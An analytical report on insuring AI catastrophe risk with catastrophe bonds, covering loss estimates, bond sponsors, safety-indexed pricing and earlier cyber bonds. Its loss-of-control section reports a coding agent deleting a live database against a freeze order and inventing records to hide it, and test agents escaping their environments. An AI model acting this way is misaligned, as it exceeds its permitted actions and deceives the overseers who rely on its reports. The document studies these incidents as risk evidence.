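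No one appears to have published an estimate of the insured loss from such a failure. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues were still urging risk modellers to build AI catastrophe scenarios that include a probable maximum loss, roughly the largest loss an insurer should plan for. The CrowdStrike figures are the best available proxy. They suit a sudden outage, which people notice at once and engineers can fix, but they probably understate the cost of wrong advice, which can injure people for months before anyone notices.

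Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none above that. They give no calculation for this threshold, and their accompanying examples are economic losses. If 10% to 20% of a $50 billion economic loss were insured, as with CrowdStrike, claims would total $5 billion to $10 billion. The $6.7 billion middle estimate of what reinsurers and bond investors might pay for one AI event, which is based on different evidence, falls within that range.

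### AI-enabled cyberattack on infrastructure

Many companies and utilities run the same operating systems, cloud services and industrial software. An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in one of these products can use it against every user until the maker issues a fix and they install it. AI makes such flaws much easier to find and use.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly at the time. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the model wrote working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor wrote two in several hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. In February 2026 a single hacker had already used commercial coding agents running on older, weaker models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take more than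 150 gigabytes of data, potentially exposing up to 195 million people. One agent generated and carried out about 75% of the remote activity.

Defenders use the same tools. Mozilla used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Currat and colleagues conclude that the net effect could be higher or lower cyber losses. For a catastrophe bond, average losses matter less than the worst case, and a water utility that takes a year to install a repair remains exposed during that time, even if the software's maker released the repair quickly.

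Such an attack could lead to claims on property policies as well as cyber ones. In one German case, attackers used deceptive emails to enter a steel mill's office network, then took over the plant's controls. The blast furnace shut down uncontrollably, causing massive damage. However, many policies exclude state-sponsored attacks, terrorism or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insured loss from a blackout could depend on whether investigators blame a criminal gang or a foreign government.

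Two older scenarios can serve as proxies, though neither involves AI. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, developed the better known one with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (Lloyd's, 2023). In it, a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. According to Lloyd's, the model starts from a five-year forecast of economic growth and estimates how much output the attack would remove.

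Lloyd's estimated that the attack would cause a global loss of $3.5 trillion, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. This figure is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by likelihood. The mildest, with about 84% of the weight, would cost $2.2 trillion, and the worst would cost $16 trillion. The average implies a loss of roughly $9 trillion for the middle one. The estimate measures lost economic output, most of which is uninsured. Worldwide cyber premiums were only about $9 billion a year when Lloyd's published it.

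The other scenario, *Business Blackout*, was published by Lloyd's and the same Cambridge centre in 2015. It is more useful to a bond designer because it includes insurance claims. Attackers damage 50 generators and cut power to much of the northeastern United States. The attack costs the American economy $243 billion, or just over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers pay between $21 billion and $71 billion, which is 7% to 9% of the economic loss. They would probably pay a smaller share today because they have since tightened the cyber wording in their policies.

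### AI-assisted biological attack

An AI model could help someone without expert training make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The loss would then grow much as it does in a natural pandemic. People fall ill and die, and lockdowns and travel restrictions cause much of the economic damage.

Life and health insurers would probably receive the largest claims. AI exclusions in commercial liability policies would not reduce these claims, since a life policy usually pays for a death from disease whether or not AI helped to create the pathogen. Businesses would recover much less, because their policies for lost income usually require physical damage to property and many insurers excluded communicable disease after COVID-19. Victims might also sue the developer of the model, but OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million would pay a million claimants only $300 each.

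There appears to be no published loss estimate for an AI-assisted attack. The nearest proxy is a pandemic scenario from Lloyd's (2024), a later entry in the same series as the payments attack. In that scenario, the world loses $13.6 trillion of output over five years, with a range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. The series seems to include no newer cyber scenario and none about AI.

A second proxy is COVID-19, which Trout and colleagues estimate cost the United States alone about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars. More than half of that is the value of lost life and health, which the Lloyd's figure leaves out, so the two numbers are not comparable. A deliberate attack could cost far less than either figure if health authorities contained a clumsy release within one city, or far more if the attacker chose a pathogen deadlier than any in the historical record behind the Lloyd's scenario.

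### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. Small failures of this type have already happened. In one case, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover this up, though its operators could still switch it off.

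In 2026, AI agents under test at leading developers got out of their test environments and into outside computer systems. These incidents caused no substantial reported damage, so they give no basis for a loss estimate, but they show how losses could occur. An agent with a hacker's skills can harm firms that have never bought anything from its developer and have no contract capping what the developer owes them.

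Losses could also spread from one agent to another. Agents that share data or trade with one another can set off chain reactions, as automated trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues believe no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

Existing policies fit these events poorly. Cyber insurance generally covers unauthorized access, but a company whose own agent causes a loss gave that agent access deliberately. An outside firm that the agent harms has a clearer claim, because it never authorized the agent's access. Liability insurers usually exclude intentional harm, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent deceives both its developer and its user.

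No published estimate of insured losses from loss of control seems to exist. The cyberattack figures are a fair proxy for a limited episode in which an agent damages computer systems before people stop it. At the extreme, some experts warn of human extinction, but a dollar figure for that would not help a bond designer because no payment could repair it.

### The step from $100 billion to trillions

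More generally, Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Insurers would suddenly withdraw cover for AI, companies would stop adopting it, regulators would react harshly and investors would pull out.

They did not model these effects. The $100 billion figure is an illustration, and the extrapolation to trillions is based on analogies with two cyber scenarios from 2014 and 2015 and with the attacks of September 11, 2001. After those attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Banks required terrorism cover for loans, so large construction projects stopped until the government intervened.

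The figures for September 11 support a much smaller ratio of total to direct loss. In 2026 dollars, the attacks caused about $14 billion of loss in lives and $42 billion in property, while the total including lost output was about $150 billion, or 2.7 times the direct loss. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total loss of about $270 billion. A total of $3 trillion would need a ratio of 30. The 2015 scenario, *Business Blackout*, barely passes $1 trillion in its most extreme version. Support for the larger ratio therefore comes mostly from the 2014 scenario, about malicious code hidden in corporate software.

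An AI disaster could still have a higher ratio than September 11 did. AI-related companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, so a collapse of confidence in AI would hurt many investors besides the owners of damaged property. A loss of several trillion dollars is possible, but there is little evidence that it is likely.

A bond's sponsor should care more about the $100 billion, because insurers owe nothing when share prices fall or firms cancel investments, except in some lawsuits against company directors. But reinsurers invest their own capital, so a crash in AI shares could shrink the funds they hold to pay claims just as the claims arrive.

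### Setting the losses against the capital

The table compares four sizes of insured loss with the capital totals. The last column uses the middle estimate of capacity for one AI event.

| Insured loss | Share of reinsurance capital ($800bn) | Share of alternative capital ($144.5bn) | Share of all catastrophe bonds ($67.6bn) | Compared with estimated AI capacity ($6.7bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.25% | 7% | 15% | 1.5 times |
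| $100 billion | 12.5% | 69% | 148% | 15 times |
| $1 trillion | 125% | 692% | 1,479% | 149 times |
| $3.5 trillion | 438% | 2,422% | 5,178% | 522 times |

These ratios assume that all of the loss is insured and that all of the capital is available to pay it. Neither assumption is realistic, partly because the same capital must also back every other risk that reinsurers and investors cover.

A loss of $100 billion would equal 12.5% of reinsurance capital and about 1.5 times the value of all outstanding catastrophe bonds. It would also be nearly twice the $50 billion to $60 billion of capital that reinsurers hold above the requirement of S&P's strictest test. If reinsurers bore the whole loss, many would probably survive with weaker ratings and sell less cover of every kind the following year. Primary insurers would bear part of it, though, which would reduce the strain on reinsurers.

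The assumption that everything is insured is most misleading in the bottom row, which matches the headline figure from Lloyd's. The next table applies the range of insured shares from past cyber losses to three sizes of economic loss.

| Economic loss | Insured loss at 1% | Insured loss at 10% | Insured loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion |
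| $3.5 trillion | $35 billion | $350 billion | $1,050 billion |

The insured share matters about as much as the size of the catastrophe. A $3.5 trillion loss with 1% insured would cost insurers slightly more than a $100 billion loss with 30% insured. The highest share is least plausible for the largest losses, because policy limits cap what insurers pay.

If insurance covered 1% of a $100 billion catastrophe, as in the first column, insurers could easily pay the $1 billion, and victims and governments would bear the other $99 billion. If it covered 30%, insurers would owe $30 billion. If reinsurers and bond investors bore about three-quarters of that, as the reinsurer did for each covered hospital claim, they would owe roughly $22 billion, more than three times the estimated capacity.

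## Choosing the sponsor and deciding whether the bond should reward safety

A bond's sponsor determines which losses from an AI catastrophe the bond covers. The most likely first sponsor is a reinsurer, because it already carries AI risk and knows the bond market. But under the two most detailed proposals for an AI bond, the sponsors would be AI developers, because the cost of cover could make them more careful. This could work in principle, but the sums proposed so far are too small to influence a large developer, and few developers have a strong reason to volunteer.

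### What each sponsor would cover

| Sponsor | Loss covered | Who pays the spread | Who receives the money | Do injured third parties benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Court awards against the developer, or a fixed sum after a defined event | The developer | The developer, or victims if the contract names them | Only if the money is reserved for them or the developer uses it to pay them |
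| Insurer or reinsurer | Claims on many policies from one AI failure | The insurer or reinsurer, which recovers the cost through its prices | The insurer or reinsurer | Indirectly, because it can pay its claims more reliably |
| Industry pool | Members' losses above what each member keeps | The members, through their contributions | The pool, which pays its members' claims | Yes, if a member owes them money and the pool's rules cover the claim |

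In the hospital example, the reinsurer recovers the cost of its bond from insurers, which charge hospitals more. Injured patients gain little directly, since the hospitals' insurers owe them the same awards whether or not the bond pays.

A bond sponsored by the developer of the faulty model would cover a different loss. The developer's terms cap what the hospitals can recover from it, so the bond would matter mainly if patients sued the developer directly. If they sued only the hospitals, a bond that covered court awards against the developer would pay nothing, even though the developer's model caused the harm.

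Suppose the patients sue the developer and win more than it can pay. If the SPV pays the developer, a bankruptcy court might divide the money among all the developer's creditors, including banks and landlords. A designer who wants victims to benefit should have the SPV pay into a trust for them.

An industry pool could be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues recommend one for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Afroze draws on the shipowners' mutual clubs that date from 1855. Friedman (2025) would go further and make AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, so each has a reason to monitor the others.

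Sharing costs also weakens each member's incentive to limit risk. If one of five members takes a risk that adds $5 million a year to the pool's expected costs, and all five contribute equally, that member pays only $1 million of it. To restore the incentive, the pool would have to charge riskier members more.

Users of AI could also form a pool. Leung and colleagues see captives and risk retention groups as the next plausible private option for sectors that use AI in similar ways. Both are insurers owned by firms with similar risks. Members would keep their everyday losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones. Hospitals whose insurers have excluded AI could get reinsurance this way.

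### Developer bonds priced by a safety index

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that frontier developers sponsor bonds against extreme harms, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that badly damages a power grid. The online magazine *AI Frontiers* published the proposal in January. Gabriel Weil is a law professor, and Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk and could gain business from such bonds.

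Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent assessment of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. Nobody appears to have built such an index. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or standards body could draw on work by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluate models for dangerous behaviour, and by AVERI, which develops audits of frontier developers. Participating developers would have to publish risk data and submit to outside audits.

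The proposal derives the size of the first bonds from what developers might be willing to pay:

| Step | At a 14% spread | At a 10% spread |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment per developer | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developers taking part | 5 | 5 |
| Total yearly payment | $50 million | $50 million |
| Collateral (payment divided by spread) | $357 million | $500 million |

Reti and Weil round this to between $350 million and $500 million. They base the $10 million on the hundreds of millions that frontier developers already spend each year on safety research and compliance. That shows developers could afford the payment, but not that they would want the cover.

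Reti and Weil also assume that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would all take part. Google and Meta could pay a loss of this size themselves, so they may have less reason to join. If only OpenAI and Anthropic joined, their $20 million a year would support $143 million to $200 million in coverage. The estimate of $350 million to $500 million is therefore optimistic for a voluntary market, although Reti and Weil call it a floor.

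The five developers could each have their own bond or share one. Separate bonds would give each developer only $71 million to $100 million of cover. With a shared bond, the first developer to cause a catastrophe could use up the whole amount and leave the other four with no cover. A shared bond would also be riskier for investors. If each developer had an independent 2% chance per year of wiping out the collateral, the shared bond would have almost a 10% chance per year of losing it all. Investors would then demand a much higher spread, so $50 million a year would buy far less cover.

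Ordinary insurance might be cheaper at this scale than a bond at 10% to 14%. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover catastrophic AI risks for 6% to 10% of the policy limit, but they would offer at most a few hundred million dollars. A bond would therefore be most useful above roughly $500 million, where Trout expects the insurance market to fail.

Reti and Weil think the bonds could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by regulation, more participants and investor confidence, but they give no calculation. At the same spreads, that amount would cost sponsors $300 million to $700 million a year, or $60 million to $140 million for each of five developers. The market looks able to absorb the first bonds, but to reach that larger amount, AI alone would have to attract about as much money as all perils other than natural catastrophes combined, for which investors held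 $3.7 billion of bonds at the end of 2025.

### Bonds for the misbehaviour of current systems

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) also makes the developer the sponsor, but it deals with current AI systems rather than extreme catastrophes. The bonds would target "rogue" behaviours, such as persistent false answers where accuracy matters, or specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Each developer would define the payout event for its own bond, and accredited auditors would then rate that definition and the developer's risk management. Any payout would go directly from escrow to victims.

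Some of the harms that Papyshev and colleagues discuss are far too small for a bond. In one case, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 to a man whom its Gemini model had wrongly identified as the owner of a betting site. The legal work for a bond would cost many times that. The researchers expect ordinary insurance to handle predictable incidents, so their bonds would make most sense for a fault that harmed thousands of people at once.

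Their main contribution is a model of how investors would set the yield. An AI system has an impact Z, which can be good or bad, and investors lose all their principal if Z is at or below a threshold τ. Investors believe that Z follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean μ (the expected impact) and width s (a low s means predictable behaviour). The chance of a payout is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

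Investors can also choose a safe asset, which turns each dollar into r dollars. The bond turns each dollar into R dollars if no payout occurs. Competition among investors moves R until both choices are equally attractive:

(1 − p) × u(R) = u(r), where u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

Here u is the investor's utility, or satisfaction, from wealth w, and a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The table applies the model with a = 1, r = 1.04 and invented values for the AI system.

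| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Return above the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | −10 | 1.8% | 3.4 points |
| Better expected impact | 5 | 3 | −10 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
| More predictable behaviour | 2 | 2.4 | −10 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
| Narrower payout event | 2 | 3 | −13 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |

Developers can thus lower their costs by making a system more beneficial or more predictable. Predictability helps only if μ is above τ. If μ were below τ, investors would already expect a disaster, and greater certainty would make them demand a higher return, but Papyshev and colleagues reasonably assume that such a system would be banned or boycotted.

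The bottom row shows a weakness in the proposal, which is that a developer can earn the same discount by defining a payout event that hardly ever happens, and such a bond protects nobody. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand higher yields when a definition is too narrow or vague. Vague wording would worry investors, but the paper's equations imply that they would accept a lower yield for narrow cover. Regulators or victims' representatives would therefore have to set a minimum standard for the definition.

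Another assumption in the model is that disclosure reduces uncertainty without changing the expected impact. But a real audit may reveal that a system is worse than investors thought, so developers with bad news would have a reason to disclose as little as possible.

### Whether a cheaper spread makes developers safer

Insurance can weaken the incentive to prevent losses, a problem called moral hazard. A spread that falls as safety improves can restore that incentive, or even strengthen it if the discount is large enough.

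Suppose a developer has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that leads to $100 million in court awards against it. A safety measure would halve that chance. Without a bond, the measure would save the developer an average of $1 million a year in awards.

The developer now sponsors a $100 million bond with a spread of 14% that would pay the whole award. Adopting the measure no longer saves the developer anything on awards. But if the measure improves the developer's index score enough to cut the spread to 12%, the developer saves $2 million a year. With a less accurate index, the spread might fall only to 13.5%, which saves $500,000 a year.

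| Yearly cost of the measure | No bond (saves $1 million) | Good index (saves $2 million) | Poor index (saves $0.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| $1.5 million | Rejects | Adopts | Rejects |
| $0.8 million | Adopts | Adopts | Rejects |

The bond with a good index leads the developer to adopt a $1.5 million measure it would otherwise have rejected. The bond with a poor index leads the developer to reject a $0.8 million measure it would otherwise have adopted.

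The index can be useful without being very accurate. The spread in this example is seven times the expected loss. If investors kept that ratio and knew that the measure halved the risk, they would cut the spread to 7%. The developer would save $7 million a year, so it would adopt even the $5 million measure. An index that secured only one-seventh of that discount would give the developer the same incentive to reduce risk as it had without a bond.

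The bond still cannot make the developer consider all the harm it might cause. If the catastrophe costs society $3 billion, as in the hospital example, halving its probability saves society an average of $30 million a year. The developer's own savings depend on the $100 million of cover, so it would reject many safety measures whose benefits to society exceed their cost.

The amounts in Reti and Weil's proposal are also tiny for a frontier developer. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024. A $2 million saving would be 0.04% of that, and even the full $10 million payment would be 0.2%. Delaying a major model's release by a month to finish safety tests could easily cost more. The index might therefore encourage cheap improvements but would hardly affect when a developer releases a model.

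A retention would help at any scale. Suppose the awards would be $150 million, with the developer paying the first $50 million and the bond paying the rest. Halving the chance of the catastrophe then saves the developer $500,000 a year on the retention, on top of any discount. Even with the poor index, it saves $1 million in total, so it adopts the $0.8 million measure. The American terrorism insurance programme requires insurers to pay a deductible before the government shares their losses, which Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe as a way to keep insurers' "skin in the game".

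A retention works only if the developer can pay it. A startup that would go bankrupt in the catastrophe anyway has little reason to worry about the first $50 million, unless it has to set the money aside in advance.

### What insurers do that bond investors cannot

Trout argues that insurance makes firms safer if they were taking too little care before they bought it and if insurers can correct this despite moral hazard. The first condition clearly holds for frontier AI catastrophes. Developers are racing for market share, each pays for safety research that also benefits its rivals, and young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate rare disasters.

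Trout concluded that competition and overconfidence distort developers' decisions more than their inability to pay for the harm they cause, which Trout had expected to be the main problem. On their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid $20 billion, though several startups probably could not. A bond that rewards safety with a discount of a few million dollars therefore does little to slow a race for a market that developers expect to be enormous.

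The second condition is harder to meet. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews have mixed results. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms less careful, whereas cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. The catastrophic cases are more like AI, which is a good reason not to dismiss the safety argument.

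In those cases, however, the cover came from insurers, which have more ways to influence a client than bond investors do. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. An insurer can also require specific safeguards, refuse to renew a policy or contest a claim.

Investors in a catastrophe bond have no inspectors and usually cannot withdraw their money before the bond matures, so they would depend on the index and the auditors behind it. Trout and colleagues conclude that catastrophe bonds "cannot substitute for the machinery of standard setting, underwriting, and auditing." This is a strong argument for an insurer, reinsurer or mutual as sponsor. Such a sponsor could inspect developers and set conditions, keep the first part of any loss, and use a bond only for the amount too large for its own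 capital.

If developers pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies do when the companies they rate pay them. Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation, that auditors be barred from selling advice to the developers they audit, and that an oversight board review some reports at random. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would not enable an auditor to predict how a model will behave. Papyshev and colleagues accept that an audit can certify only that a developer manages its risks well.

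Developers could also improve their scores without improving safety. Trout describes insurers that helped clients comply superficially or hide damaging information, because this was a cheaper way to reduce legal liability than preventing harm. An index based on documents would encourage the same behaviour. Surprise tests of models and confidential interviews with staff would be harder to game, but they would cost more and developers would have to agree to them.

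### Weak demand and mandatory cover

The safety incentive works only if developers sponsor the bonds. Reti and Weil acknowledge that developers are not automatically liable for all the harm their models cause, but they expect companies to want protection as lawsuits accumulate. In November 2025, for example, seven families sued frontier developers, claiming that chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. These lawsuits show that developers face legal risk, but not that courts would hold them responsible for a catastrophe in which a user, a hospital or a criminal also played a part.

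Developers that have valuable assets but could not easily pay a large loss themselves have the most to gain from a bond. Alphabet can pay large losses itself, though it has used catastrophe bonds to cover earthquakes. A startup with few assets gains little from cover for damages it would never pay in full. Anthropic is a more plausible sponsor, since it has valuable assets to protect and has warned investors that its insurance may fall short.

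A legal requirement could create the missing demand. Reti and Weil suggest requiring developers to have a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of their licence. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends mandatory insurance for certain AI uses, together with strict liability for some harms, which means victims would not have to prove negligence.

Trout warns that an insurance requirement would achieve little if it covered many firms and many kinds of harm with limits around $100 million. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and the largest developers would use their own captive insurers, which have no reason to be strict with their owners. Trout would instead require each of the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would not accept a captive that insures only its owner.

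A developer-sponsored bond would fit awkwardly into that scheme. Unlike a captive, it would bring in outside money, but it would lack the specialised insurer that Trout wants to supervise developers. Five separate $2 billion bonds would also cost developers between $1 billion and $1.4 billion a year at the spreads Reti and Weil assume. They would tie up $10 billion, nearly three times the amount outstanding for all perils other than natural catastrophes.

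Trout prefers a mutual owned by the developers, backed by a threat to force insurers into a joint association if the developers fail to form the mutual. A mutual that promised each of five members $2 billion in cover could hold far less than $10 billion, provided that one fault could not cause a catastrophe at several members at once. It could then sponsor a single bond to cover the top part of one $2 billion loss.

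## Checking bonds already issued for comparable risks

Investors have bought bonds against cyberattacks, cloud outages, pandemics and terrorism. Like AI, these risks have little loss history, a human cause or both. The bonds are small, and the largest cyber bond so far is $300 million. However, the spreads its sponsor pays fell by about a third in two years, so a new risk need not stay expensive to insure.

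### Terms and outcomes

Most of these bonds have an indemnity trigger, so they pay according to the sponsor's own losses. One has an industry-loss trigger, based on the total cost to all insurers. The cloud and pandemic bonds have parametric triggers.

| Bond (sponsor) | Issued | Size | Covered event | Trigger | Expected loss | Spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairney, three private deals (Beazley) | 2023 | $81.5m | Major cyber event | Indemnity | – | – | Matured |
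| Long Walk Re (AXIS) | Nov 2023 | $75m | Systemic cyber event | Indemnity | 1.97% | 9.75% | Term over, no known payout |
| PoleStar Re 2024-1 (Beazley) | Dec 2023 | $140m | Major cyber event | Indemnity | 1.26% | 13% | Term over, no known payout |
| East Lane Re VII 2024-1 (Chubb) | Dec 2023 | $150m | Widespread cyber event | Indemnity | 1.39% | 9.25% | Matured March 2026 |
| Matterhorn Re 2023-1 (Swiss Re) | Dec 2023 | $50m | US cyber event costing insurers $9bn or more | Industry loss | 1.72% | 12% | Runs to end of 2026 |
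| PoleStar Re 2024-2 (Beazley) | May 2024 | $160m | Major cyber event | Indemnity | 1.26% | 13.25% | Runs to end of 2026 |
| PoleStar Re 2024-3 (Beazley) | Sept 2024 | $210m | Major cyber event | Indemnity | 0.93% | 10.5% | Runs to end of 2027 |
| PoleStar Re 2026-1, three classes (Beazley) | Dec 2025 | $300m | Major cyber event | Indemnity | 0.82%, 1.31%, 2.05% | 7%, 9%, 10.5% | Runs to end of 2028 |
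| East Lane Re VII 2026-1 (Chubb) | Dec 2025 | $150m | A year's cyber events combined | Indemnity | 1.57% | 8.5% | Runs to end of 2027 |
| Cumulus Re 2024-1 (Hannover Re) | March 2024 | $13.75m | Cloud outage | Parametric | – | – | Matured, no payout |
| Cumulus Re 2025-1 (Hannover Re) | March 2025 | $20m | Cloud outage | Parametric | – | – | Matured, no payout |
| Cumulus Re 2026-1 (Hannover Re) | March 2026 | $35m | Cloud outage | Parametric | – | Sold at 93% of face value | Runs to April 2027 |
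| Pandemic notes, Class A (World Bank) | 2017 | $225m | Influenza or coronavirus | Parametric | – | 6.5% | Investors lost one-sixth |
| Pandemic notes, Class B (World Bank) | 2017 | $95m | Coronavirus, Ebola and others | Parametric | – | 11.1% | Investors lost everything |
| Baltic PCC, first bond (Pool Re) | Feb 2019 | £75m | Terrorism in Britain | Indemnity | – | – | Matured |
| Baltic PCC 2022-1 (Pool Re) | March 2022 | – | Terrorism in Britain | Indemnity | – | – | Matured |
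| Baltic PCC 2025-1 (Pool Re) | Spring 2025 | £100m | Terrorism in Britain | Indemnity | – | 5.9% | In force |
| Baltic PCC 2026-1 (Pool Re) | March 2026 | £100m | Terrorism in Britain | Indemnity | 2.52% | 5.5% | Runs to March 2029 |

### How cyber bonds grew

Beazley, a London insurer, sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023. It privately sold $45 million of notes that, for one year, covered losses above $300 million from a single event, according to Artemis' *Beazley cyber cat bond (Cairney)*. The bond also covered technology errors and omissions, which is liability for faulty technology products and services and would include some claims against AI vendors.

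Two more private deals took the year's total to $81.5 million by Artemis' count, or $71.5 million in a table from the Geneva Association (2026). Four insurers and reinsurers then sold $415 million of cyber bonds under Rule 144A in the last two months of 2023.

AXIS went first and got the easiest reception from investors, offering 10% and ending up paying 9.75%, according to Artemis' *Long Walk Reinsurance Ltd. (Series 2024-1)*. AXIS's chief financial officer, Peter Vogt, told Insurance Journal (2023) that the deal would "serve as a template" for the market. Beazley and Chubb had to pay the top of their proposed ranges, but Beazley raised $140 million after first seeking $75 million, according to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-1)*, and Chubb raised $150 million after first seeking $100 million.

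Swiss Re had the most difficulty selling its bond, which pays if a single event costs insurers at least $9 billion in the United States. Investors lose everything at $11.5 billion. Artemis' *Matterhorn Re Ltd. (Series 2023-1)* shows that Swiss Re proposed a spread of 10% to 11%, had to raise it to 12%, and still sold only the $50 million it had planned. Artemis attributed this to the new type of trigger, which may be right, but the bond was also the fourth cyber bond in a few weeks. Its multiple of 7.0 was barely above Chubb's 6.7, so the new trigger seems to have cost Swiss Re little.

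Comparisons of multiples between sponsors can mislead in any case. Beazley paid a multiple of 10.3 in December 2023, about twice the 4.9 that AXIS paid a month earlier. But the modelling firm RMS estimated the expected loss for Beazley, and its competitor CyberCube estimated it for the other three. If investors thought the RMS figure was too low, they would have asked for a higher spread, and Beazley's multiple would look high even if they thought the two bonds equally risky. An AI bond would probably face the same problem, since no one has tested an AI catastrophe model against a real catastrophe.

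In May 2024, Beazley obtained another $160 million of catastrophe bond cover at 13.25%, slightly more than it had paid for the earlier cover. In *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-2)*, Artemis assumes that both cover the same layer. The CrowdStrike outage happened two months later.

### After the CrowdStrike outage

The outage's insured losses were far too small to trigger the cyber bonds. Parametrix's estimate implied insured losses of $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion for the Fortune 500. To reach the $500 million attachment point of its first two PoleStar bonds, Beazley would have had to bear more than 90% of the loss at the lower figure, or nearly half at the higher one. Triggering the Swiss Re bond would have taken a loss at least eight times the higher figure.

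Investor demand also held up after the outage. In September 2024 Beazley offered $75 million of new notes and sold $210 million, according to Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-3)*. Beazley paid the top of its proposed range, and the multiple rose from 10.5 to 11.3. The outage may have contributed, but this bond also covered a more remote layer, starting at $800 million. Multiples tend to be higher for remote layers because investors want a minimum return however unlikely the loss.

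By December 2025 cyber cover had become much cheaper. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* reports that Beazley sold $300 million of notes in three classes, up from a target of $200 million. The middle class has a spread of 9%, compared with 13% for Beazley's first PoleStar bond, although their expected losses are similar (1.31% and 1.26%). The safest class pays 7%, compared with 10.5% for the slightly riskier bond of September 2024. In total Beazley now pays about $25 million a year for $300 million of cover, compared with $18 million for $140 million before.

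Part of the fall came from a drop in spreads across the catastrophe bond market rather than from cyber risk. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond momentum persists in Q1 2026* (2026) describes that drop as continuing into 2026. An AI sponsor that entered the market after a bad hurricane season could face much higher prices.

The three classes also show how a sponsor can use bonds without relying on them for a whole layer. Each class pays only a share of the losses in its layer, and Beazley must find other reinsurance for the rest or keep it. Suppose one cyber event cost Beazley $1.2 billion:

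| Class | Layer of Beazley's loss | Notes sold | Share of the layer | Investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | $500m to $600m | $60m | 60% | $60m |
| B | $600m to $1bn | $100m | 25% | $100m |
| A | $1bn to $1.4bn | $140m | 35% | $70m |

The bond would pay $230 million, and Beazley and its other reinsurers would bear the remaining $970 million.

Chubb tried a different structure in the same month. It offered investors a choice between a bond that covered single events and one that covered a year's events combined, and placed only the second. According to Artemis' *East Lane Re VII Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*, this is the first cyber bond of its kind. Chubb adds up its losses from every cyber event that costs it more than $25 million, and the bond covers the part of the total between $600 million and $750 million. If Chubb had ten events of $65 million each, the bond would pay out $50 million,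 whereas a bond covering only single events above $600 million would pay nothing.

Investors accepted the lowest spread Chubb had proposed, 8.5%. The resulting multiple of 5.4 was no higher than the range Chubb had suggested for the single-event version. This is encouraging for AI, because using a yearly total avoids most disputes over whether claims from one faulty model count as a single event. But someone must still decide which claims belong together to apply the $25 million threshold.

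### What an AI sponsor could copy from the cyber deals

The reinsurer in the hospital example wanted a bond for its losses between $500 million and $600 million, with an expected loss of 2% and a spread of 8%. Beazley's Class C notes cover the same layer of Beazley's cyber losses with almost the same expected loss, and investors required a spread of 10.5%. Investors would be unlikely to charge less for AI risk, which they know less well.

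Beazley's approach is probably the most useful precedent. It started with a private one-year deal among a few specialist funds and reached $300 million in under three years. Beazley also kept the first $300 million of any loss in 2023, and later the first $500 million, so investors knew it would lose money before they did. A reinsurer with a large book of AI policies could do the same.

However, no such book exists yet. When Beazley approached investors, insurers had been selling cyber policies for roughly 20 years, and two modelling firms could estimate the losses. Every sponsor of a cyber bond so far has been an insurer or reinsurer with its own book of cyber policies. No software company has sponsored one to cover damage from its own products, so a bond sponsored by an AI developer would have no close precedent among cyber bonds.

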